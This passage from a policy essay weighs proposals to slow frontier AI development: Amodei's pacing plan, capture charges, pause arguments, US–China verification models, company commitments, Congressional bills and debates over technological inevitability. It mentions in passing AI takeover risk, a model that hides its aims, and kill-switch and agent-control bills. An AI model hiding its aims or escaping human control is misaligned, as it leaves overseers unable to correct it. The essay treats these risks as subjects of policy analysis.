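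Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Hassabis and Musk also backed the call. Their support fits the two-company game, in which everyone gains from slowing together. It also didn't require any of them to slow down until the others did.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, accept outside testing, and host embedded evaluators. Regulators could block models that reached certain capabilities without matching safety improvements. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

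The wait is the most direct limit on a feedback loop, but its effect may be modest. If a company produces a much stronger model every six months and the wait adds two or three months to each cycle, the pace falls by a quarter to a third. The pace would have to fall by half to cancel the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic. The company could reduce the effect further by using the wait for work that does not need the new model.

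Amodei defends Anthropic's part in the competition as a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standards still far too low, and therefore not worth spreading if doing so speeds up everyone.

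#### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November, which raised a record $81 billion, made some people suspect a sales pitch. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had already told Scientific American that he did not think the company's earlier proposal for a coordinated slowdown was genuine, because Amodei seemed to want to go "full speed ahead". On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model, and the company's shares rose 15.9% that day (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

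The rise weakens the claim that investors always punish caution, though share prices move for many reasons, so it does not show what investors thought of the delay. A delay is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay, because it gives rivals time to catch up.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, instead accused Anthropic's Jack Clark in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was using fear to obtain rules that favoured it. In December 2026 Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" that Sacks had also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. The concern is reasonable because large companies can pay for audits more easily than small ones.

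The details of the plan count against the charge. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei's fears were sincere. But sincere people can still write rules that suit their employer, so legislators need to examine each rule whatever they think of the motive.

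#### Competition law

Companies that agree to hold back their products can break competition law, since rivals usually do this to raise prices. In Gan's model, the common limit is also the pace that maximises the companies' joint profit. This gives the companies a real interest in a slowdown and the authorities a reason to be suspicious of one.

Under US guidance, officials are more lenient towards qualifying joint research and safety standards, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks this can help distinguish a safety standard from a deal on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. A law that set the same limit for everyone would remove the need for a private deal.

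### The case for pausing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI later that year.

The argument for a pause has become stronger since then because the estimated danger is closer. Someone who accepts Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover within a year has little reason to continue development while safety researchers catch up.

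In Gan's model, a shared limit that delays the end point by at most 12 months leaves a 47% risk, compared with 6% when the delay has no cap. Under its assumptions, a delay of a few months would leave most of the risk in place. The benefit comes from safety research done during the delay, so a pause in which researchers learned little would achieve much less.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because it could let authoritarian states lead and would delay AI's benefits. But slowing development may be almost as hard to enforce as pausing it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could restrain AI, argues that a state needs largely the same monitoring of chips and training runs for either. If so, feasibility is a weak reason to prefer slowing down, and the choice depends more on the risks and benefits of each.

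Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than either, and have proposed a permanent ban on building "superintelligence". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar wrote in response to Amodei's second essay, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

### Whether China and the United States could check each other

The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China has some reason to think so, because Amodei wants to negotiate with it about safety while keeping American controls on chip exports, which would preserve the American lead during a slowdown.

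Chip controls also make an agreement between the two countries easier to enforce, though they give China less reason to sign it. Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, and the leader has that long to detect and answer the breach. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

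The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause and a secret programme would catch up faster each month. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. Monitoring becomes too expensive once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 32, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start.

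The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause from 2035, far longer than any of these periods. The model's dates depend on invented national payoffs and would change with better data. The model also leaves out a serious risk that inspectors checking a data centre may learn military or commercial secrets. Still, it gives negotiators a practical target. They could limit the growth in computing power, or make inspections cheaper, before the pause begins.

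The two governments have taken one small step, a planned hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced after a state visit in September.

### What companies had done by December 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of directors to oversee the results. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The one-page text has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

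Gan uses the race model to estimate that such audits would cut the risk from 75% to 54% if they made every company raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. The companies would respond to the lower risk by using the rest of their computing power for capability research.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone beyond the accord. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

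Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, and Amodei says the company will wait longer if safety work is not ready. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.5 months, a six-week delay to all progress would leave the time horizon about a quarter shorter than it would otherwise be. Amodei considers the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

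OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safeguards improve, and the first limit would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure models' perplexity, or how well they predict text, alongside other evaluations.

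Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They rely on an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, which is an argument for Amodei's approach.

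### What the bills in Congress would require

Congress had passed none of its main AI safety bills by early December. Several of the early proposals followed the attack on Hugging Face and address narrow problems. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the government's standards agency to develop ways to find and control AI agents, according to WLRN.

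Three broader proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Transformer compared them in "The strongest AI bills yet" in December:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
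- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal form of pacing. It has one Republican backer, and it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.5 months, models would by then be completing tasks about 35 times as long as those they could complete when the act became law.

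## Whether the advance of AI is inevitable

Much of the case for racing assumes that somebody will build far more powerful AI whatever anyone else decides. People who call this inevitable may mean that technology follows a course people don't control, that competition will always push someone into building it, or that the date or the outcome is already fixed. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, competition might guarantee that someone eventually builds superintelligence but still allow decades of delay.

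### Technology with a logic of its own

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Kurzweil makes the best-known case for it in computing. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. His curve of computing speed per dollar keeps rising through two world wars and the Great Depression, although most of the inventors were unaware of the trend. Inventors also often reach the same result independently. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. If someone else would have made the same invention anyway, individual choices seem to matter little.

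Historians of technology mostly reject this view. Allan Dafoe described how they came to reject it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Dafoe studied technological determinism as an academic before leading work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul had treated technology almost as an independent force. Later scholars studied particular inventions closely and found many dead ends and people with competing ideas and interests. Nobody knew in advance, for example, what a bicycle would end up looking like.

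Dafoe noticed that scholars who study single decisions tend to find human choice, while those who study centuries tend to find determinism. He thinks the long-run patterns are real even if close study misses them. In the same way, people could correctly observe that the tides follow the moon long before anyone could explain why.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil gives an economic explanation for the growth, crediting a competitive market in which each small improvement pays for itself. On this account, the growth comes from many people trying to outdo each other rather than from the logic of technology. Some of the steadiness was also deliberate. From the 1990s, chipmakers published a shared roadmap of the advances they would need to keep up with Moore's law, and their suppliers planned around it.

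The curve also can't show whether anyone could have stopped the progress it tracks, because no powerful government tried. Progress continued through wars, but the armies fighting them wanted faster computers.

### Competition that forces someone to build

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe proposed a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism, in which military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technology, without technology needing a will of its own. Groups can at first use or ignore a new technology as they like. But if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others must copy that group or risk losing resources to it. Over time, the ways of life that survive are the ones that compete well, even if nobody prefers them.

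How long a group can hold out against a technology depends on how large an advantage it gives those who adopt it. If one economy grows by 3% a year and another by 2%, the ratio of the first to the second increases by a factor of about 2.6 in a century. If AI raised growth to 12% in one country and left it at 2% in the other, the ratio would increase by the same factor in just over ten years.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, restricted firearms and most foreign contact. Dafoe says they brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This is an exaggeration, because Japanese gunsmiths kept working on a small scale and farmers used guns against wild animals. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon, demanded trade, and promised to return with more ships. Within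 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

The example supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also shows how long competition can take to force a country to change. Japan kept to its own choices for two centuries, helped by the sea around it and the West's lack of interest. Dafoe chose the case because it was unusually clear, so we can't infer from it how often competition overrides a society's choices.

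Advanced AI fits the mechanism better than most technologies, since it could bring both wealth and military power. But the mechanism assumes that adopters benefit. Dafoe allows for cases where they don't by adding the natural environment as a further test, because a society can defeat its neighbours and still destroy the environment it depends on. A country that built an AI it could not control would be in a similar position. The argument from competition is strongest for AI that people can control, and much weaker for the kind that worries Christiano or Kokotajlo.

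### A date or an outcome already fixed

Dafoe also gives the best argument for a fixed date, which is that a breakthrough can happen only within a limited period. Researchers understood the basic method for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful. Once computing power becomes very cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, and someone is likely to find what the others missed.

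Genewein and colleagues' estimates give a rough length for such a window. At the rates they report for cheaper hardware and better algorithms, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 4.5 each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10,000 in under eight years. If algorithms stopped improving, that drop would take 28 years, so the length of the window depends on how much research people do.

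Governments could also move the date by limiting training runs. The compute used in the largest runs now grows about fourfold a year and algorithms improve about threefold, which together make a twelvefold yearly gain. If governments froze the size of the largest runs and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, five years of progress at today's pace would take just over 11 years. If a lack of hardware for experiments also slowed algorithmic improvement to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 31. A strong software feedback loop would shorten both delays, and a freeze that some countries ignored would achieve less. Still, policy could plausibly delay the date by six years or more.

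Even if powerful AI arrived on schedule, people could influence what came with it. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car. He supports early AI safety work for this reason, but warns that the market would have supplied some of it anyway. Without researchers motivated by safety, the technique that made chatbots follow instructions might have arrived about two years later. Safety researchers therefore contribute most when they work on problems that companies don't need to solve to sell today's products, such as a model that hides its aims.

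### How Anthropic's language changed in 2026

All three meanings appear in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. It describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei wrote that AI almost emerges by itself from data and computation because the recipe is so simple, and that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He also argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every democracy slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential continued, though he said it might not.

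From this Amodei concluded that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", and that it could be slowed only slightly. He thought democracies could gain a lead of a few years by denying chips to authoritarian states, and use some of that lead to build more carefully.

The tone had changed by June, when Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" and that an effective slowdown would probably be good. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In September Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

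Amodei's position changed less than those quotations suggest. He still wants to keep China from overtaking the United States, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also called for better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In November he still considered a pause infeasible, but he no longer claimed that a substantial slowdown was out of reach. In January he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian governments to stop, but eight months later he wanted democracies to try to reach an agreement with them.

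Verifying such an agreement had not become much easier in those eight months. Amodei's own explanation is the faster progress that summer and the attack on Hugging Face. In January, he had already written that stronger evidence of danger could justify much more significant action. But if new evidence of danger can make a slowdown possible, the obstacle was partly a lack of will.

Others also reason that because leaders are unwilling to slow AI down, a slowdown is impossible. In September Alberto reported that Trump had rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping had called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and concluded that it wasn't going to happen. That may prove right, but it is a prediction about what two politicians will choose, and they agreed that same month on a hotline for AI incidents.

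### Objections to the language of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race was under way. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, they argued that such talk makes people treat rivals as enemies and leaves less room to discuss how to develop AI safely. They also argued that it makes a real race more likely, which would put developers under pressure to cut corners. They suggested that governments and researchers present AI as a shared project instead.

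By 2025, American politicians and company leaders routinely described a race with China to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject that year in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that there was little evidence of an all-out effort by the Chinese government to build superintelligence, and that the American story could provoke one. Outsiders would find this hard to settle, because a government could hide such an effort. But the argument for racing needs positive evidence that the rival will not stop, and the fact that the rival is also building AI does not show that.

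*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* similarly criticizes Amodei for treating China as an existential threat when its people have the same basic desires and fears as Americans. It also points out that his January essay never mentions the United Nations. The complaint is fair but limited, because two countries whose people want the same things can still distrust each other's governments.

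Katja Grace of AI Impacts challenged the assumption that AI's advance is inevitable in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She noticed that people who thought AI might kill everyone often dismissed slowing it down without much thought. She listed technologies that people have held back despite apparent benefits, including human cloning, gene drives, geoengineering and some kinds of medical research. She also questioned whether AI is an arms race, because the winner of an arms race gets something worth having. If the first country to build superintelligence is likely to lose control of it, each country is better off not building it, whatever the others do.

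Grace's point depends on leaders believing in the danger, so much of the dispute about inevitability comes back to the dispute about risk.

Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He argues that companies race because markets and investors reward them for it, and that regulation can change those rewards. He believes Amodei is sincere, but doubts that companies can restrain themselves. Amodei compares outside evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose large fines.

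This argument is strong against the claim that companies have no choice, since their own government writes the rules. It is weaker against Dafoe's mechanism, because a government can't regulate its rivals. How much that matters depends on how far behind the rivals are. If two American companies dominate the frontier, as Alberto thinks, American law could slow most frontier development for a while.

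### Technologies that people held back

Human cloning is the clearest case of restraint in developing a technology. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many people expected a cloned child within a few years. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys, so the remaining technical obstacles can probably be overcome. Yet there is no confirmed human clone, even though the United States has no federal law against cloning people.

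Scientists have refrained from heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit, with one known exception. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third child was born from the same project, but nobody has confirmed another case since. This restraint may not last, because in 2025 American start-ups began openly raising money to research the technique.

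The Soviet biological weapons programme is the standard example of a ban failing. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992.

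| | Cost of taking part | Visibility | Who could do it | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Low | Hard to hide for long once a child is born | Many laboratories | None |
| Heritable gene editing | Low | Easy to hide until someone talks | Many laboratories | Little |
| Biological weapons | Moderate for a state | Low, since vaccine plants use similar equipment | Dozens of states | High, but hard to control |
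| Frontier AI | Billions of dollars | Data centres are visible, but what runs in them is not | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Very high |

AI looks easier to restrain than gene editing in one way: a frontier model takes a huge quantity of chips, nearly all of them from one manufacturer, whereas a small team could edit an embryo. Cloning and gene editing were restrained despite being cheap, because few people wanted the results badly enough. Demand for AI, by contrast, is enormous, and Amodei thinks the trillions of dollars a year at stake make even the simplest limits hard to pass.

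The cloning and gene-editing cases therefore refute the claim that people always build what they can, but they are only weak evidence against Dafoe's mechanism, because a country that refuses to clone people does not become poorer or weaker than one that allows it.

The Soviet case resembles AI more closely in secrecy than in consequences. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that their inputs have many other uses, and that whoever secretly continues during a pause could take the lead. But the United States did not have to restart its own programme to survive Soviet cheating, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. If a secret AI programme gave its owner a decisive advantage, other countries might have no such alternative to restarting their own programmes.

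Nuclear weapons resemble frontier AI more closely in cost and military value. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because the plants that make the fissile material are expensive and hard to hide, and partly because treaties and alliances gave other countries reasons not to build them. But the countries that already had the weapons mostly kept them. If AI follows the same pattern, limiting the number of countries that build frontier models would be much easier than getting the leading countries to stop.

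Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as proof that rivals can verify an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under inspection. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating. It delayed a contest in these missiles without ending it, but the delay lasted about three decades, which would be a very long time in AI.

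Lists like these make progress look harder to stop than it is, because people remember technologies that someone built and forget those that nobody pursued. Grace's list has the opposite weakness, since it includes technologies that may have been unattractive for other reasons.

### How a belief in inevitability could fulfil itself

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because customers believe a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. In January Amodei described the belief in inevitable doom as self-fulfilling. The belief that nobody can slow AI down could be self-fulfilling too.

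As an invented example, suppose two countries each value holding back together at 10, racing against a restrained rival at 8, racing against a racing rival at 5, and holding back alone at 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to it on average and racing is worth 8p + 5(1 − p), so it should hold back only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Both hold back if they are 80% confident, but if speeches about an unstoppable race reduce their confidence to 60%, both race and each sees its suspicion confirmed. Confidence matters most when both sides would prefer mutual restraint but do not trust each other, and it would make no difference in a true prisoner's dilemma.

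Dafoe's mechanism, competition, relies on beliefs. Wars are rare, so it works mostly through people who anticipate a threat and adapt before it arrives. He compares this to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers test a wing without crashing a plane. But a wind tunnel is useful only if it reproduces real flight conditions, and leaders' expectations about their rivals can be wrong.

People have been wrong before about what their rivals were building. The United States built the atomic bomb largely for fear that Germany would get one first, but by 1942 the German army had given up on producing one during the war. When Allied intelligence discovered in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to fear, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else carried on. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat who later defected, wrote that he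 and his colleagues had taken it for granted that the Americans were also secretly making them. In both cases the fear was understandable, given what people knew when the programmes started, but it helped to sustain programmes aimed at a rival who had dropped out.

Belief that AI's advance is inevitable could also affect decisions within one country. An engineer who thinks that someone else will build the system anyway has less reason to resign, and a legislator who thinks the same has less reason to spend years on a bill. Dafoe reports the complaint that treating artificial general intelligence as inevitable takes away citizens' power to imagine alternatives. He answers that people who want to shape history also need a realistic idea of what is possible, or they will waste their effort where competitive pressure is strongest. Both concerns are legitimate, and which one matters more depends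 on whether pessimism about changing AI's course is accurate.

No published experiment or survey appears to have tested whether believing that AI is inevitable lowers support for regulating it. Research on other subjects suggests it might. Before the 2000 US presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost found that partisans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when they thought it more likely, even if they opposed that candidate. In experiments that Kristin Laurin and colleagues published in 2012, people viewed a new restriction, such as a lower speed limit, more favorably if it was certain to take effect than if it might still fail. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported in 2020 that election forecasts given as probabilities made people more certain of the result and less inclined to vote.

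The effect could also go the other way for AI. Someone who is sure that a flood is coming may support a dam, and most Americans want AI to slow down despite years of hearing that it can't. In a simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of two passages with the same facts, one presenting powerful AI as certain and the other presenting it as a choice, and then ask both groups about a specific bill. They would also need to ask how dangerous people think AI is, because reading that powerful AI is certain may frighten people as well as discourage them.
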